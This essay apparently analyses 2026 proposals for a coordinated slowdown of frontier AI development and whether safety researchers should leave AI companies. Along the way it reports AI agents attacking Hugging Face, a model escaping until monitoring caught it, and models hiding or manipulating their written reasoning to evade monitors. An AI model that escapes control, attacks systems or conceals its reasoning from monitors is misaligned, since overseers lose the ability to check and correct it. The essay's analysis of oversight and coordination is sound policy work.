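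OpenAI's pauses were relatively easy to end because its engineers could find a vulnerability, fix it and test the fix by attacking it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's AI systems, but doubts that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Neither company has yet had to pause because it didn't know how to make its next model trustworthy, but if Mowshowitz is right, a developer may eventually have to. It couldn't then use containment tests to decide when to resume, and might have to wait for years.

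## The attempt at a joint slowdown in 2026

A company that had to wait years to learn how to make its next model trustworthy would lose much less if its rivals waited too. In 2023, outsiders asked AI companies for a joint pause, but none followed. In 2026, the heads of several leading companies said publicly that they favored slowing down together, but the accord their companies signed at the White House that September did not require a slowdown.

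### From an open letter to a petition by insiders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) attributes the failure to mistrust, since no lab could be confident that the others would pause too.

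In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

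The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a count showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Musk's company was absent from the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

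The petition asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter text would have lost signatures, and that people can support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that the time has come. That is a good defense of the petition, but it also means the signatures don't show how many of these employees would accept a slowdown.

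### Pachocki's warning and Amodei's plan

On September 6, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki went further than the petition, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

His main technical reason was that OpenAI was losing its best way of monitoring its models. The models reason in writing before they act, and OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training doesn't encourage them to hide bad intentions. Monitors can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

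Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. He also wrote that OpenAI is working toward AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think researchers should collectively accelerate this work greatly. OpenAI therefore needs its rivals to slow down before it can do what its chief scientist thinks is best for everyone.

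Amodei published a plan for getting them to do so on September 12. It has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others.
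2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said the same day that they agreed. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Agreeing with the essay did not commit any of them to a particular pace of development.

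### Why developers who want to slow down may race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone might be safer going slowly, but anyone who slows down alone could lose. In an illustrative game with invented scores, two developers each score 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing earns a developer one more point whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

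These scores ignore the possibility of catastrophe. Suppose that if either developer races, both lose c points, because an AI that escaped human control would harm both. Each developer then faces these scores:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 3 | −c |
| Race | 4 − c | 1 − c |

If c is 2, a developer whose rival is going slowly scores 3 by going slowly too and 2 by racing, so neither gains by breaking a slowdown that both are keeping. If the rival is racing, the developer scores −2 by going slowly and −1 by racing. The catastrophe does the same harm either way, so the developer does better by racing. Whenever c is greater than 1, developers who are both going slowly or both racing will tend to stay that way.

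Each developer's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. A developer does better by going slowly if the probability that its rival will also go slowly is greater than 1/c. This threshold is 50 percent when c is 2, 20 percent when c is 5, and 80 percent when c is 1.25. Persuading developers that the danger is greater reduces the trust they need, and inspections can provide some of the trust they lack.

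Real developers also make this choice many times. Suppose c is only 0.5, so that racing is the better choice if they choose only once. A developer that broke a slowdown would gain half a point, but if its rival then raced too, it would lose 2.5 points in every later round. The threat of retaliation could sustain the agreement if rivals noticed cheating quickly. It would not deter a developer that expected to win the race permanently with one last sprint, which might be possible if the sprint led to superintelligence. A slowdown should therefore be easier to arrange while everyone still thinks superintelligence is some way off.

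### When a state would gain by pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model of two states that could each develop superintelligence. A state scores 1 if it safely develops superintelligence first and 1 − W if its rival does, where W measures how much winning matters. If either loses control, both lose C. Racing makes a state faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A state that pauses to work on safety avoids this risk and may still win.

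The formulas in their appendix give the level of C at which pausing becomes better. The table applies them to a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a modest lead is usually enough to win.

| State's chance of winning if both make the same choice | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 90% (the leader) | 0 | 1.0 |
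| 10% (the follower) | 3.7 | 16.8 |

A C of 1.6 means losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, equal rivals will keep a joint pause if they trust each other and race if they don't, as the two developers do when c is above 1.

In the model, unlike in the simple game, a follower is much harder to persuade to pause than a leader. If C is 2, the leader in the table would pause whatever its rival did. The follower would then race, because that would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Promising to share the benefits would help. If the loser got 30 percent of what the winner gained, the follower would join a pause once C passed 2.3 instead of 3.7.

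Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite the AI safety institutes that several have created since 2023. They also find that states race more readily when confident that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress in 2026 has probably increased both the fear and the confidence, so it could have made a joint pause either more or less likely.

The paper's result also depends on the generous assumption that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. If nobody knew how to align it even after a long pause, states would gain less by waiting and then building it, though they could still gain by not building it at all. The model has only two players, who choose once. According to the paper, more players would probably make a pause harder to keep.

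### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying customers across the country and are seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

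Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs' case rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, and Altman had answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say this proves that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. In September the case was at its earliest stage, and no court had decided whether there was an agreement.

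A joint pause carries legal risk regardless of how this suit ends. US courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are one such kind, and Felstead thinks a court could see a joint pause that way. Even a court willing to consider a justification might reject one based on safety. In an earlier case, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

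Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses after its model fails a danger test, and its competitors then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but companies have little assurance that the others will pause. A binding contract gives more assurance but is the most likely to be illegal. The parts that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company separately hires the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test can still hold back another's product.

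A law requiring every developer to stop at a given level of danger would largely solve this problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer objects to private deals between profit-seeking companies. That worry is reasonable even for someone who wants AI to slow down, because competitors could use safety as an excuse to release fewer products and charge more.

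In September, however, Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Politicians have another reason to hesitate because roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. The novelist Sloan writes in *Pacing consensus* (2026) that international coordination on AI is too abstract to excite voters. But surveys cited by Roussel and colleagues found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, so politicians who wanted to act would have some public support.

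### China and the problem of checking

Even a lawful American slowdown could fail if Chinese developers kept going. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian states, shape the rules. Amodei presents his plan as a way to gain time for safety without giving up the American lead.

That makes the US government more likely to accept the second step of his plan, but it makes China less likely to accept the third. Under a deal that protected the American lead, China would have to accept second place, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the follower already has the strongest reason to race. China would probably want something in return, such as a share of the benefits or stricter limits on the leader. It might also agree simply because it feared losing control of AI, a risk that would be at least as great for its own developers as for American ones.

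Each side would also need to know that the other had slowed down. Felstead reports that Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include several well-resourced labs in more than one country stopping on the same terms and checking on one another. The labs would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. MIRI's draft treaty would provide some of the checking by tracking chips and inspecting data centers.

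A slowdown may be harder to check than a halt. Any large training run would violate a halt, but a slowdown allows some runs, so inspectors have to judge whether those runs are making AI more capable too quickly. A company could also obey a limit on the size of its training runs while its AI agents searched for better methods. Evaluators inside the company might notice this, but only in countries that let them in.

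### Karpf's objection to companies setting the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the companies should not decide how fast to go. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Karpf says all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they hindered it. Karpf also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

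Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside banks, but banks admit those officials because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic would have no such power. Evaluators paid far less than the staff around them would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, and those paid as much would probably depend on its investors. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

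Karpf is right that evaluators are a weak check on a company that can dismiss them. They can still be useful, since outside investigators have already published embarrassing details of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair, because Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory and says the other steps need government help. But if governments refuse, only the companies' own promises remain, and Karpf's criticism applies in full.

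### What the companies signed

The White House offered the companies an agreement without new regulation. On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

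- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

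The accord gained some deadlines on December 3, when the companies met members of the president's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. A company could do all of this without slowing down, provided it kept finding and fixing problems. The audits may still help a later slowdown, because rivals can't trust one another's promises without an outside check.

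### What a developer owes before the others agree

Suppose every leading developer sincerely accepts a duty to stop if the others stop. They could all keep scaling without violating it, because each would be waiting for the rest. Such a duty means little unless it also requires them to work toward an agreement to stop now.

Whether a developer must slow down before there is an agreement depends on what slowing down alone would achieve. In the game with invented scores, a developer that slows down alone loses one point and prevents nothing, since one racer is enough to cause the catastrophe. If that were true of AI, a company could reasonably wait for the others. But two racers may well be more dangerous than one, because each pushes the other to hurry and either could have an accident. In that case, slowing down alone would reduce the danger. The scores also include only the harm to the two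 developers, while a real catastrophe would mostly harm people who never joined the race. A company that gave those people proper weight would slow down alone long before its own interests required it.

Rivals' behavior can therefore excuse a developer from a long pause that would make nobody safer, but it can't excuse training a model that the developer expects to escape control. A rival's willingness to cause a catastrophe doesn't make it permissible for the developer to cause it first.

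Meanwhile, a developer can do several things alone. It can publish what evidence would make it stop and what evidence it would need to resume, and let someone else judge whether that evidence exists. It can admit inspectors before its rivals do, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping and gives those rivals one less reason to distrust it. It can also lobby for a law that would bind it along with everyone else, which carries less antitrust risk than a private deal. Short slowdowns like OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay give rivals a chance to do the same, and the losses are bearable.

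Anthropic has done more of this than most, with its embedded evaluators and its statement that it expects to pause if others verifiably do. But a developer that may have to stop should also make sure it can afford to. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which was a step in that direction, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic has gone ahead with its own share sale and has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it would still have to pay for if its rivals agreed to stop.

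## Whether researchers should leave AI companies

A researcher who thinks an AI company is moving too fast can quit without waiting for rival companies to agree to slow down. Several people left OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer and fall of 2026 and publicly explained why. Others who share their fears have stayed, often because they expect someone less careful would take over their work.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

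Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the thread in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

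In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what the race would make it do later. Fortune (2026) criticized him for providing no documents or specific examples. That limits what his resignation can prove about Anthropic's conduct, but his main claim was that the people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone, and some of those people confirmed his claim.

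Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, did so the same evening. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of this happening within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, he thinks current models pose little risk but fears the superintelligence that could emerge once AI improves itself.

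Hubinger has stayed. Another Anthropic safety researcher wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they made a similar choice because they hoped safety research would make extinction less likely. The researcher said that the plan, if there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. He wants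 AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that same week after it failed its safety tests. So OpenAI does sometimes stop a model in time. But Robinson objects that a company that relies on finding problems after creating them will eventually find one too late.

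### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio went further than either of them. In a letter to AI researchers published by the news site Transformer on October 8, he (2026) told those who truly prioritize safety that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals would be worse, because he thinks none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

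Bengio doesn't condemn people who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also invites them to join his nonprofit, LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but, he writes, lacks time and people. He is recruiting as well as advising, though it would be hard to ask people to leave without suggesting what they might do next.

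One argument against leaving is that if the people who care most about safety go, the companies will keep scaling without them. Only insiders could have built the monitoring system that caught OpenAI's escaping model in September, because outsiders can't see the company's training runs. Holden Karnofsky argues more generally that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. He has an unusually large interest in this being true, because his wife co-founded Anthropic.

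Joe Carlsmith's case for joining is more persuasive because he concedes that a wiser world would not let any company do what Anthropic is doing. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that he joined anyway, to help design Claude's character. If Anthropic is going to train Claude regardless, somebody will decide how it should behave in situations its instructions don't cover, and a philosopher who takes the danger seriously may decide better than whoever would otherwise do it. Carlsmith is not confident that Anthropic is the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out.

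This is a good reason for Carlsmith to take that job. It would not justify a pretraining researcher taking Coxon's old job, because it applies only to people whose work makes the models safer and who would do that work better than whoever would otherwise be hired.

### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams described this kind of choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research more zealously. If only the results matter, George should accept, but Williams thought this reasoning missed something important about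 George.

Jonathan Glover looked at the same excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a tiny share of a harm still counts. An employee who speeds up dangerous AI by a few minutes can't dismiss that contribution on the grounds that thousands of colleagues do the same.

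But being replaceable is different from making a small contribution. If a bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers are no better off. Glover took the excuse that someone else would do it anyway more seriously, but thought anyone using it should also count the side effects of taking part, such as the example it sets for others.

Whether a careful employee does any good therefore depends on who would likely replace them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher's work cuts the risk of human extinction by 50 in a million, and that the next-best candidate's work would cut it by 30 in a million. The researcher also gets more done than that candidate would, and some of the results make models more capable, as the research behind RLHF did. The additional capability research brings dangerous AI slightly closer, which raises the risk by 5 in a million. The table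 compares this researcher with a capabilities researcher at the same company who argues for caution in meetings.

| Chances in a million | Safety researcher | Capabilities researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the careful person removes | 50 | 5 |
| Less: risk the replacement would remove | 30 | 0 |
| Less: risk added by working faster than the replacement | 5 | 20 |
| Net reduction in risk | 15 | −15 |

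With 8 billion people alive, a 15-in-a-million chance of everyone dying amounts to 120,000 expected deaths. That gives the safety researcher a powerful reason to stay at an AI company and the capabilities researcher an equally powerful reason to leave.

The third row favors George because his rival would have worked faster than he would. That is probably unusual in AI, where companies compete fiercely for the best researchers, so the replacement for one who leaves is likely to be somewhat slower. A capabilities researcher who wanted to imitate George would have to hold back at work while being paid to do the opposite, and would probably not keep the job for long.

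The calculation also leaves out each person's alternatives. If the safety researcher could reduce the risk by 20 in a million at an outside evaluator, again compared with whoever would otherwise be hired there, leaving would be better than staying. Replacing the researcher could also affect other organizations. If the company hired from a safety nonprofit, the nonprofit would lose a researcher.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR shortly before Coxon resigned. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He thinks governments are unlikely to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing, and he wants to show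 that independent checks are possible. He may well be harder to replace at METR than he was at Anthropic, because few outside evaluators know how an AI company works from the inside.

All these figures are guesses, and small changes to them reverse the answer. Nobody can measure how much risk the safety researcher's replacement would remove or how much the speed-up would add. If the replacement removed 40 chances in a million instead of 30, and the speed-up added 10 instead of 5, the benefit of staying would disappear.

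### Taking part in something wrong

Some reasons for leaving don't depend on the replacement. *Complicity* (2000), by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that each airman could truthfully say the city would have burned without him. Kutz argues that the airmen were still accountable for what they did together, because each knowingly joined a shared plan to do it.

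On this view, a researcher who trains ever more capable models, as Coxon did, shares responsibility for the danger they create, even if somebody else would have trained them. A safety researcher is more like an army medic, whose purpose is to limit the harm, but the comparison fits some safety jobs better than others. Published alignment research can help everyone. Safeguards that a company needs before it can sell a model also help it sell the model, and a safety report may reassure the public about a launch that should not have happened. A safety researcher's share of responsibility seems much smaller if the researcher can delay a launch or publish unwelcome results.

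Complicity matters only if the company is doing something wrong. Carlsmith can answer that Anthropic is making the best of a race it didn't start. That answer is weaker if Anthropic has sped up the race, and it doesn't address the risk to people who never agreed to it.

Williams's own objection was about integrity. George has built his life partly around opposing such weapons. If he must take the job whenever that would lead to a better outcome, then what he does with his life depends on how unscrupulous the other candidates are. Williams thought it absurd to demand that someone set aside his deepest convictions for this reason. Glover was more suspicious of people who refuse in order to avoid doing wrong themselves, since their refusal does nothing to help the victims.

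Integrity gives researchers a good reason to refuse work they find abhorrent, even if they haven't proved that refusing will help. But it doesn't oblige everyone else to refuse. Someone whose deepest conviction is that somebody has to make AI safe could stay at Anthropic without compromising their integrity.

### The signal sent by leaving

Resignations can also change what other people do. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Within roughly two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

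Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. By September, most Americans opposed building data centers near their homes, so they were more willing to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also warns that claims can spread mainly because people keep hearing them, whether or not they are true. A researcher thinking of resigning to send a signal should therefore expect it to reach far fewer people than Coxon's did.

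Coxon's post also spread further because Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, confirmed it. People who stay can speak out too, but outsiders have more reason to doubt them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many dismissed Hubinger's post as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear. Coxon's post is harder to dismiss this way because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

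If worried employees leave an AI company one at a time, it loses the people most likely to object the next time it wants to hurry. Employees would have more influence if they threatened to leave together, because no company could replace nearly all its staff at once. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. The 1,224 people who signed the July 2026 petition have never made a threat like that, but they would have far more influence if they agreed on what would make them stop work than if each decided alone.

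### Pay, colleagues and judgment

It is easier to overestimate how useful a job is when it pays well. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, but he recognizes that the shares may still distort his judgment. A reader asked why he would accept them at all when his work includes evaluating Claude's character, which could lead him to conclude that Anthropic should not release a model. Refusing the shares, or irrevocably promising them to charity, would remove more of the temptation than arranging his finances this way.

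Colleagues may influence researchers as much as money does, because a compromise feels normal when everyone nearby has made it too. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course was very risky. In an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, he describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. He also told Axios that people sometimes seem excessively paranoid about OpenAI or China, which helps them to justify continuing.

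Bengio thinks he went through something similar as a university professor. He writes that for years he played down warnings about AI because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. People outside the companies have biases too. A critic who has built a reputation on warning about AI will find it hard to conclude that Anthropic is doing some good. But insiders need to be more suspicious than critics of conclusions that suit them, because an insider who is wrong may help train a dangerous model.

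### Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He hated the idea of such a weapon, but he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year, he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. Historians usually count him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience before it produced a bomb.

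In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat tried to explain why the other scientists stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers, and he thought the majority were content to let somebody else decide. Coxon would recognize most of these attitudes.

Rotblat's departure didn't slow the project, and the bomb was ready less than seven months later. He had agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his leaving didn't signal his objections to them either. Scientists who stayed and objected also failed to prevent the bombing. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the project signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them.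 Truman apparently didn't see it before the bombing. Rotblat had more influence afterward, through decades of work for disarmament that won him a share of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Rotblat joined because Germany might build an atomic bomb, which gave him a clear point at which to leave, and he left when he learned that Germany was not building one. An AI researcher who stays because a rival might be worse has no such stopping point, since there will nearly always be another rival. To avoid staying indefinitely, the researcher also needs conditions for leaving that concern his or her own employer.

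### Conditions a researcher could set in advance

Karnofsky's condition for walking away, an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, is sensible, but a researcher who waited for it might be leaving too late to help. Earlier and more easily checked conditions might include these:

- The company resumes training after a serious escape without fixing the cause.
- It shuts out its outside evaluators, or punishes someone for an honest safety report.
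- Its main rivals verifiably slow down and it does not.
- It moves the researcher from safety work to capabilities work.
- A year passes in which the researcher can't name a decision that his or her work improved.

The last condition is the most useful for safety researchers, because the case for their staying depends on whether they make a difference. Capabilities researchers who believe something like Hubinger's estimate should instead ask what would justify staying at all. Bengio's advice is much more convincing when addressed to them.

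Private conditions for leaving have the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise to pause, because whoever wrote them can reinterpret them when they apply. Writing them down before taking the job would help, as would giving them to a friend outside the industry who could ask about them every few months. The friend could not see confidential evidence, and employees who share it could lose their jobs. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. So the conditions should rely as far as possible on facts that become public, such as whether evaluators still have access.

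Researchers also need to be able to afford to leave. Someone who takes on a mortgage that only an AI company's salary can pay has in effect decided not to resign, without noticing it. Having a few months' savings and talking to a possible next employer would make it easier to decide honestly whether to leave.
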